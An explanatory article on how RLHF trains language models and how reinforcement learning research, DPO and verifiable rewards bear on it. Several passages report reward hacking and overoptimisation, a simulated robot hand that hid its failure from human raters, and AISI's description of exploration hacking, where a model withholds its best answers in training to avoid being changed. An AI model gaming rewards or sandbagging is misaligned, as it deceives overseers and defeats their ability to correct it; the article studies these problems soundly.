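# What reinforcement learning research can contribute to RLHF for language models

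## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward learned from people's judgements. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Reinforcement learning (RL) is older and broader, and covers any system that tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. RLHF needs the human comparisons because most readers can pick the better of two explanations or refusals, but nobody can write a formula for what makes an explanation clear or a refusal tactful.

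Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers trained a neural network to infer a reward from these choices. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip. Researchers applied the method to text summarisation in 2019 and 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI fine-tuned with the method to follow many kinds of instructions. ChatGPT made the approach famous later that year.

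### From demonstrations to a reward model

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may not answer a request. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. The first stage of the pipeline, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples to teach the model to answer. OpenAI's labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The fit to held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass over this data, but the team made 16 passes because the extra ones improved human ratings. Closer imitation of the demonstrations therefore did not always produce the answers people preferred.

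The next step is to collect preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine completions (the full texts a model produces in answer to a prompt). Ranking four completions yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that developers avoid asking for scores because people use scales differently, which makes the scores noisy and uncalibrated. Comparisons are noisy too. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

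The reward model learns from these comparisons to give any completion a single score. OpenAI started from the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a score. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

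Nobody ever tells the reward model what score a completion deserves, so the training has to work from choices alone. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every completion y has a hidden score r(x, y) for the prompt x, and that the probability of preferring one completion to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

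P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs in which people chose y₁ and rejected y₂:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Suppose the reward model gives two completions scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring completion 73% of the time. If the labeller chooses it, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chooses the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

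The prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as any other pair 1.0 apart. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The model can represent disagreement only as a small gap. A 73% majority produces a gap of about 1.0 whether everyone found the choice close or a quarter of the readers firmly wanted the other answer. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of unseen labellers 69.6% of the time. This fit is respectable given the noise, since one labeller's choice predicts another's about as well.

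### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last stage needs prompts but no new human labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts. The language model, which RL researchers call the policy, writes a completion, and the reward model scores it. An RL algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy.

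If the score were the only target, the policy could drift into text that the reward model rates highly and people do not. Hugging Face gives gibberish that fools the reward model as the typical result. This is a case of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. The usual precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, the reference model, and to charge the policy for departing from it. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, training maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's own completions y, of

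r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The logarithm compares how probable the completion is under the two models. Its average over the policy's completions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β controls how strongly this difference is penalized, and researchers call the whole term the KL penalty.

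If a completion has a score of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 5 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), the policy is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the reference model to write it. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. A second completion that scores 1.8 with a ratio of only 1 nat has a higher net reward, 1.7. With β at 0.02, the first completion has the higher net reward, 1.9 against 1.78. Very small changes per token can add up to a large ratio for a whole text. Spread over 100 tokens, 5 nats means that each token became about 5% more likely on average.

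The model can still lose some of its earlier abilities despite the penalty. After RL on customers' prompts, InstructGPT did worse on several public language benchmarks, a loss that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls an "alignment tax". Raising β reduced reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two of the affected benchmarks. Mixing in training on pretraining text worked better, though a gap remained on some tasks, including translation.

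The pipeline succeeded by the measure it trained for, human preference. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Labellers who had contributed no training data showed about the same preference, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 contractors. But the training did not make its answers reliably correct. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and gave a paragraph of possible reasons.

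OpenAI notes that the second and third stages can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's completions and training a new reward model on them. In practice, most of its comparisons were of completions from the supervised models, so the reward model learned mainly from text unlike what the policy would produce later in training.

### The same problem in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

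RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state and picks an action, then receives a reward, and the environment moves it to a new state. An episode is one run from start to finish. Text generation can be described this way by treating either each token or the whole completion as an action. Treating the whole completion as one action makes the task a contextual bandit, a problem in which the system sees a context, chooses once and receives a reward, with no later states.

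| RL term | Contextual bandit | Token-level Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| State | None beyond the prompt, which is the context | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | The whole completion | The next token |
| Transition | None | The chosen token joins the end of the text |
| Episode | One prompt and one completion | All steps up to the marker that ends the text |
| Policy | Probability of a completion given the prompt | Probability of the next token given the text so far |
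| Reward | Reward model score minus the KL penalty | A KL charge at every token, with the score added at the last |

The InstructGPT team described its setting as a bandit environment. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) treats each token as an action but also arrives at a contextual bandit, because the only reward comes after the last token and is not discounted. Discounting shrinks rewards that arrive later, which in a game helps to balance immediate gains against distant ones. In a 500-token answer, a discount factor of 0.99 per token would leave the first token with less than 1% of the final score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert sees no principled reason to give early tokens less credit when the score is for the whole answer, and reports that virtually all RLHF code sets the factor to 1.

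*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) goes further and calls the token-level formulation a source of misconception, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. In most RL problems, the same action can lead to different states, and the system must learn how its environment behaves. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. An update that makes the completion more likely is therefore a sum of updates that make each token more likely, all weighted by the same reward, which means the token-level gradient is the same as the bandit gradient.

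The token-level and bandit views carry the same information when a completion gets a single reward at the end, but they differ when each token gets its own reward, as in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the token-level view allows rewards that guide learning along the way, while the bandit view removes any need to explore how the environment behaves. Lambert explains that the choice also affects the code. Under the bandit view, an algorithm calculates the advantage, which is how much better a completion did than expected, and applies the same value to every token. Under the token-level view, an additional learned model can estimate a separate advantage at each position. Whether those estimates are good enough to justify the additional model is an empirical question.

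### What differs from classical reinforcement learning

RLHF for language models differs most from RL for Atari games in its starting point. An Atari agent typically begins with random moves and, according to Christiano and colleagues, needs thousands of hours of play to become good. A language model could not learn by starting with random tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a typical size according to Hugging Face, allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them noise. RLHF works because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already concentrated the policy's probability on sensible text, and RL mostly shifts probability among completions the policy can already produce. The starting model's coverage, which is how much probability it gives to good completions, therefore limits what RL can reinforce.

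The reward also differs from a game's score, which is part of the game. A reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and training can exploit its errors. It also gives a long answer a single number at the end, with no indication of which sentence earned it. In the basic setup, a completion has no effect on the next prompt in the dataset, whereas a chess move changes the board and draws a reply. This last difference is shrinking as developers train models to run code, call tools and browse the web, because those actions have consequences that the model must then deal with. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again in this kind of training.

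RLHF uses the same distinction between on-policy and off-policy training as classical RL. On-policy training uses completions sampled from the current policy, and off-policy training uses completions from an older version of it or from a different model. Suppose the policy writes 512 completions and the algorithm makes four updates from them, using 128 at a time. Only the first update is strictly on-policy, because it changes the weights. The extreme off-policy case is training on a fixed set of preference pairs with no new sampling, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

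The mathematics behind PPO and related algorithms assumes on-policy data, but Lambert points out that large training runs never quite provide it. Waiting for every completion to finish before each update leaves expensive processors idle, especially with reasoning models, whose answers can run to 100,000 tokens or more. Developers therefore have one group of machines generate text while another updates the weights, and accept that the text comes from a slightly outdated policy. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

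### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Those reasoning models mostly learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the loop of sampling, scoring and updating but replaces the reward model with a check. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give unit tests for code and formal verification of proofs as examples. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the check can compare the answer with 408 and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, without a labeller or a Bradley–Terry model.

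Gains have been large where such checks exist. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scored 71.0. They also report that researchers disagree about how much reasoning ability RLVR adds beyond what pretraining supplied.

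Many requests to language models, such as one for a condolence letter, have no correct answer to check the output against. In the prompt dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. For open-ended requests, a reward learned from human preferences is often the only signal available, even though it contains errors.

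Developers also make different training choices with the two rewards. Lambert reports that KL penalties became less common as RLVR spread, and that many developers switched them off entirely. This is easier to justify when the reward comes from checking an answer against a known correct one than when it comes from a network's prediction of human preferences, although checks can also be wrong, as when unit tests pass broken code. Much of the recent work on RL algorithms for language models uses mathematics and code, where a correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes. A reward model can become less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on, so an algorithm that does well on mathematics still needs to be tested with a learned reward.

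## Why practitioners asked reinforcement learning researchers for help

Practitioners asked for help within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla published the Hugging Face introduction to RLHF. Most of it explains the training pipeline, but the ending describes "huge swaths of unexplored design options", many of them in the RL optimiser, the algorithm that uses reward model scores to update the policy.

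Developers had not settled some basic questions, including which model to start from, how large to make the reward model, and how many of the policy's parameters to hold fixed during RL. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind used the same size of network, 70 billion parameters, for both the policy and the reward model. Several organisations had chosen PPO largely because it was mature and well documented, which let their engineers focus on how to update a very large model across many machines. DeepMind had used a different algorithm, advantage actor-critic, on its Gopher model, and nobody outside the company had reproduced that work.

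The four practitioners called PPO "a relatively old algorithm" and saw no structural reason why another could not do better. They proposed offline RL, which learns from a fixed dataset without collecting new data during training, because it would require less work from the reward model. Under PPO, the reward model, itself a large network, has to score every completion the policy writes, so a run that uses 250,000 completions needs 250,000 scores. An offline method that makes five passes over 50,000 stored completions needs only 50,000. They added that nobody had documented how RLHF trades exploration (trying unfamiliar completions) against exploitation (repeating the kinds that already score well). They said that work on these questions would at least teach people how RLHF functions, even if performance did not improve.

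Lambert, who came to language models from RL, returned to the subject in October 2023 in *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He named exploration and computation as the weak points of the RL stage. Other advances in generative AI had come from enormous amounts of data and computing power, and the RL stage used far less of both than the rest of training. PPO learns from a batch of completions and then, for the most part, does not reuse it. Lambert thought PPO had no way to use more information, though he did not think it used what it had badly.

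His complaint about exploration was more fundamental. In most RL, the system explores by gathering its own new data. In RLHF, the prompts, the comparisons behind the reward model and the policy's existing abilities fix in advance what training can encounter. Developers got new data by paying people to write it. Nothing rewards the policy for novelty unless the novelty happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model. And because each completion counts as one action, the algorithm has no sequence of actions from which to learn that an early choice led to a better result later.

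Lambert thought RL could contribute most in conversations of several turns, with a person or, more likely, another language model playing the user. He conceded that the engineering was hard, since training slows almost to a halt if it has to wait for human replies. He also thought ordinary preference training would probably not use classic RL algorithms at all. The request to RL researchers had changed in under a year: in 2022 the suggestion was to try other optimisers on the existing task, and by late 2023 Lambert wanted a task with enough steps for RL to matter.

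### Which problems better methods could fix

A few months before that post, 32 researchers published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which listed 23 problems, grouped them by the part of RLHF in which they arise, and labelled each one tractable or fundamental. Better methods within RLHF should be able to deal with a tractable problem, while overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

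| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People cannot evaluate very difficult tasks well (fundamental) |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking, meaning high scores for unwanted behaviour (fundamental) |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | Policies are hard to optimise effectively (tractable) |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 | The policy moves towards text on which the reward model is inaccurate (tractable) |

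The policy and joint-training rows, which cover the stages that use RL algorithms, contain eight problems, six of them labelled tractable. Casper and colleagues explain the labels only briefly. They write only that "advancements in RL methodology" can address the difficulty of optimising policies. For mode collapse, in which RL makes a model's outputs less varied, they suggest forms of RL that aim for a chosen distribution of answers when variety matters. It does not always matter. For example, an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes should answer "probably" every time, rather than yes nine times in ten and no the tenth.

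Many of the feedback problems would remain however good the optimiser was. Casper and colleagues describe two kinds of behaviour, A and B. Evaluators always give A a value of 1. They recognise B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and give it 0. Their average value for B is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices would score A about 0.4 higher than B, and a better optimiser would make the policy produce A more reliably.

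Lambert, whom Casper and colleagues thank for his comments, responded that summer in another Interconnects post, *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. He expected the survey to become a starting point for graduate students and policymakers, but he thought it was bold to label the problems when machine learning was moving so fast. He wrote that many of the labels looked "flipped" from an RL perspective.

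He did not list the ones he meant, but some candidates are easy to find. Casper and colleagues label policy optimisation tractable, yet in the same paragraph they call the balance between exploration and exploitation "a fundamental yet open challenge" for deep RL. Researchers who have spent years on that challenge might well object to the label "tractable". Reward hacking is the obvious candidate for the opposite objection. It counts as fundamental because an imperfect reward model always leaves some possibility of it, but an RL researcher may be content to keep it small, for example by collecting fresh comparisons before the policy drifts too far.

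Much of the disagreement is about what counts as solving a problem, and the survey is not consistent about this. Casper and colleagues call human mistakes tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would help, though they grant that such mistakes "can never fully be overcome". They also grant that better sampling would help with reward models that generalise badly, but they call that problem fundamental because no finite sample covers every case. They describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as "soft". The reasons they give for each problem are a better guide to where RL research could help than the labels.

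Lambert also complained that the survey presented faults of the current technical set-up as lasting problems with RLHF. If he was right, there was more for RL researchers to do than the survey's count of ten fundamental problems suggests.

### The same request in 2025 and 2026

The more recent calls mostly concern post-training, which covers supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, RLVR and whatever else developers do after pretraining. In June 2025 the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) hosted a workshop in Lyon, *Foundations of Post-training* (2025), that invited specialists in theoretical RL, optimisation and statistics to identify research opportunities. ICLR (2025), a large machine-learning conference, accepted a workshop for 2026 on how to scale post-training. The workshop's organisers wrote that post-training at scale "remains poorly understood" and that academic work on principled methods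 was only beginning. For pretraining, by contrast, researchers have scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance changes with more data and computing power. Jain (2026), one of the organisers, sent the call for papers to the Reinforcement Learning Mailing List in January.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) starts from the same complaint and offers a theoretical account of why RL tends to make models more confident. Its explanation is that a model's internal representations of different texts are very similar, so an update made for one text carries over to others. In July 2026, ICML, another large conference, held a session of talks on RLHF and post-training titled *Oral 3B Reinforcement Learning*. One paper in the session proposes a reward model that resists reward hacking caused by noisy labels or by a bias towards length and style.

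The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a similar request for safety reasons, although some safety researchers worry that work on RLHF mainly makes models more capable. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, the institute asks for ways to detect when a reward model's judgements disagree with evaluations kept out of training. It also asks for studies of reward learning in which the human judges see only part of each output, and for work on exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training to avoid having its behaviour changed. Possible defences from RL include a KL constraint, a bonus for varied outputs, and pessimistic estimates where data is thin.

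On its funding page, *The Alignment Project*, AISI invites people from fields that have never considered alignment, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes its chosen topics as underrated by the AI safety community. Organisers and funders have an interest in describing their subject as neglected. But people still complain that these methods are used without being well understood, even though the algorithms have changed since 2022.

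### The argument behind the request

None of these people set out the whole case for bringing in RL researchers, but it needs four premises:

1. Some of RLHF's failures come from its RL components.
2. RL researchers have studied the same problems before.
3. Their methods still work when the policy is a language model.
4. People outside the large companies can test them.

The claim that some failures come from the RL components is the easiest to support, because the policy problems in the survey can arise even when the reward model reflects human judgements accurately. How much these problems matter is less clear. In his textbook, Lambert calls RL the most complex part of the RLHF process but says that data is the largest factor in its success. His group's experiments with preference data suggest the same. In 2024, he reported in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that a better dataset raised the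 group's score by 2.9 points and that switching to PPO on the same data added another 1.2. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy improved scores on some benchmarks but not others.

On those figures, the algorithm supplied a little under a third of the combined gain. That is a useful improvement, but it is one group's result, and a different pair of datasets could easily change the proportion. The effects of data and algorithm are also hard to separate in practice. Teams usually judge a reward model by training a policy against it and reading what the policy writes. Casper and colleagues note that the outcome then depends on the choice of RL algorithm, the amount of computing power used and many smaller settings. A team that sees bad completions may not know whether the comparisons or the optimiser caused them, so even a team that cares mainly about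 data needs to understand its optimiser.

RL researchers have also met these problems before. In one robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people watched flat images of a simulated hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, where they could not tell whether it was grasping the object. Offline RL researchers have long known that a model fitted to old data becomes unreliable when a policy moves away from that data, as happens to a reward model during RLHF. When a 2023 paper reported that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he was unsurprised because of his background in model-based RL, where agents learn a model of their environment.

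But RL researchers have not necessarily solved the problems they have studied. Casper and colleagues describe deep RL as unstable, with results that depend heavily on how a network is initialised and are often hard to reproduce. An RL researcher new to RLHF may recognise a failure quickly and know which remedies have worked poorly before, but still not know how to fix it. For the feedback problems, which make up ten of the 23, psychology and human–computer interaction may be at least as useful as RL. Casper and colleagues recommend both, along with social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

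The claim that RL methods carry over to language models is the least secure of the four. Many RL techniques exist to handle long sequences of decisions in an unfamiliar environment, and basic RLHF has neither. PPO, for example, needs four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model that estimates how well a partly written completion will turn out. The value model is another large language model that developers have to train alongside the policy. Lambert reports that several research projects have since had promising results without it, using variants of REINFORCE, an RL algorithm older than PPO. The replacement also came from RL research, but some of the techniques the field developed after REINFORCE turned out to be unnecessary for RLHF.

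Offline RL also has a mixed record. Lambert believed in 2023 that OpenAI, and probably other companies, relied on it heavily, but he could point to only two recent algorithms in the public RLHF literature. DPO borrows ideas from offline RL, though people disagree about whether it is RL at all, and some conclude that preference training does not need RL. Results from mathematics and code don't resolve that question, because they come from verifiable rewards rather than preferences.

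### Data and computing power outside the large companies

To test any of this, outsiders first need human comparisons. According to the 2022 Hugging Face article, training a reward model usually took about 50,000 labelled samples. By its account, collecting them was cheap compared with hiring people to write good answers, but probably still cost more than academic labs could afford. At the time, the only large public dataset for a general-purpose language model was one released by Anthropic.

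More data is public now, but the shortage remains. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both their full human preference data and their collection methods. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Lambert calls a data contract of about $500,000 small. In his example, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Vendors favour large or famous customers, and their default terms often forbid buyers to release the data, so a university group that could afford it might still be unable to share it.

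Public comparison data also becomes less useful as models change. It works best when the completions come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in their phrasing and mistakes. A dataset built on one generation of models therefore suits the next less well, so a single large release would help only for a while. For these reasons, many new teams avoid human data and use judgements from another AI model, or a reward model that someone else has already trained.

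Researchers who study overoptimisation usually turn to simulation. They train one reward model on human data, treat its scores as the true, or "gold", reward, and use it to label the comparisons for a second reward model, which the policy then optimises. The method is cheap and lets them measure the policy against a known reward. Lambert complained in Interconnects in 2023 that the public studies all worked this way, and he doubted that such simulated rewards could ever be as good as the ones behind GPT-4 or Claude. Companies could have checked, but they were not sharing such information. Many of their employees told him at that year's ICML conference, he wrote, that they could not discuss how their results were being driven by clever reward design. Casper and colleagues wanted companies to disclose, to the public or at least to auditors, how they choose evaluators, what kind of feedback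 they collect, and how they fit and test their reward models.

Computing power is easier to get than human comparisons. By the end of 2022, outsiders already had free software for RLHF. One package, TRLX, could train models of 33 billion parameters, and the developers of another, RL4LMs, had tested it in some 2,000 experiments. But the organisers of the ICLR workshop write that frontier developers now devote a substantial and rapidly growing share of their computing power to post-training, which makes it harder to know whether a result from a small model still holds for a large one.

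Funders have begun to help with this. AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million in 2025, and AISI can add cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". One such project can have several sponsors. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists among its sponsors Amazon, the Toyota Research Institute, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the US National Science Foundation and the US military's research agency, DARPA.

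A grant at the lower end of AISI's range would cover only a fraction of even a small preference-data contract. Experiments in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoid that expense, so a university group can run them from start to finish and publish everything. This is probably one reason much more of the public evidence about RL algorithms comes from RLVR than from human preferences.

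## Whether preference training needs reinforcement learning

The invitation to RL researchers is based on the assumption that preference training contains an RL problem. Five months after Hugging Face's article, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues argued in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can avoid that problem. They rearranged the exact solution to RLHF's objective, reward minus the KL penalty, into a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs. If minimising this loss leads to the same policy, developers can skip the RL stage that better policy updates and exploration would improve.

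### The best policy in closed form

For a single prompt, the task is to find the probabilities π(y) that make the following as large as possible, where the sums run over every possible completion y:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Now define a new distribution. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

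Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) )

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*.

Suppose a prompt has only two completions. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, so the better completion gets a probability of 3.69 / 4.19 = 0.88. This policy has an average reward of 0.88 and a KL penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.72. A policy that always wrote the better completion would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, which leaves 0.65. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty.

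Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the probability of the better completion above 0.9999, and raising β to 2 would lower it to 0.62. The optimum also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had assigned the better completion a probability of 0.01, the optimal probability at a β of 0.5 would be only 0.07.

Developers cannot use the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO and similar algorithms approach π\* by trial and error, without calculating Z.

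### From the formula to a loss

DPO gets rid of Z by working backwards from the policy to the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any policy that gives every completion some probability is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two completions' scores, so the unknown term cancels. Putting the implied rewards into the ordinary reward model loss, with y₁ as the completion people chose and y₂ as the one they rejected, gives the DPO loss:

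loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

In the two-completion example, the optimal policy implies rewards of 0.28 and −0.72. The gap between them is 1.0, the same as between the original rewards of 1 and 0, and it corresponds to a 73% preference for the better completion. If many people compared the two completions and 73% of them chose the better one, the DPO loss would be lowest when the policy gave that completion a probability of 0.88, the same as under RLHF.

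Training starts from the reference model, so the gap between the implied rewards is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update makes the chosen completion more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Its weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.27 once the chosen completion's implied reward is higher by 1.0, and would be 0.73 if it were lower by 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model degenerate.

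DPO became the most popular answer to Hugging Face's 2022 proposal for offline RL. During training, it generates no new responses for a reward model to score. Researchers classify it in different ways. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it an offline RL approach, while *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists it beside RLHF under preference-based RL.

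DPO shares a weakness with other offline learning methods. Sun and van der Schaar explain that a system learning from a fixed dataset cannot explore behaviour the dataset lacks, which limits how far it can improve on what it was shown. A team working from old driving logs may have no safe way to try a new manoeuvre, but a language model can generate a new completion at any time and only needs someone or something to judge it. Developers who train language models offline do so to save computing power and engineering work, and they could switch to online training.

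### Karpathy's objection

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised a different objection in August 2024, when he argued on social media that RLHF is barely RL. He compared it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was rewarded for winning games. If AlphaGo had been trained with RLHF, people would have compared pairs of board positions, and a reward model would have learned to imitate their impressions. Karpathy expected this to work badly, because the reward would reflect people's impressions rather than wins, and the optimiser would soon find strange positions that the reward model overrated. Language models face the same difficulty, so RLHF can run only briefly before the policy starts to exploit the reward model.

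Rafailov and colleagues accept the RLHF objective and offer an easier way to optimise it. Karpathy doubted that optimising the objective very far would work with any method, but he still thought RLHF was useful because people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, had made the same point in a 2023 talk that Lambert reported in Interconnects. This difference in difficulty later became the main explanation for why sampling helps.

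### When DPO and RLHF stop agreeing

The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum under certain conditions. One condition is that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices. The model cannot describe a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but this limitation affects a standard reward model as much as DPO. The methods can differ when the other conditions, which concern the data and the network, don't hold.

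*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which DPO can favor a completion that nobody has judged. The reference model gives completions A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B, so it reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero. A policy that always writes A minimizes the loss, but so does one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time.

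RLHF rules out the second policy, because the KL penalty on C would be infinite. A real model would give C some small probability, say 0.001, and moving 90% of the policy's output there would add about 6 nats of KL divergence. RLHF penalizes that move, while the DPO loss has no term for C. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this shift in a test with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. The reward model also gave some missing responses too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the errors.

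This freedom would disappear if there were enough comparisons to cover everything the policy might write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need preference data with wider coverage than online RLHF does, because they cannot otherwise keep the policy near the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that DPO's built-in restraint works only while the policy is close to its starting point.

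One remedy is to sample completions from the current policy only to measure how far it has moved, which requires no new labels. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) separates this use of online data from collecting new judgements, and uses unlabelled completions to adjust the size of training steps. Song and colleagues had earlier combined DPO-style training with a KL penalty estimated from unlabelled samples, which narrowed but did not close the gap with online training.

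The other condition concerns what the network can represent. The closed-form solution comes from optimising over every possible policy, but a real network can express only some of them (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF still agree if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the available policies imply and the network can represent the best policy.

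If the network cannot represent the best policy, the two methods arrive at different policies. DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best fit the recorded comparisons, while RLHF finds the one whose own completions earn the most reward after the penalty. A policy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at classifying which of two completions was preferred, but worse at writing completions.

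### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

DPO did better than PPO in the first experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. They also tested both methods on writing positive film reviews, a task where the true reward was known. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, PPO must have failed to reach it.

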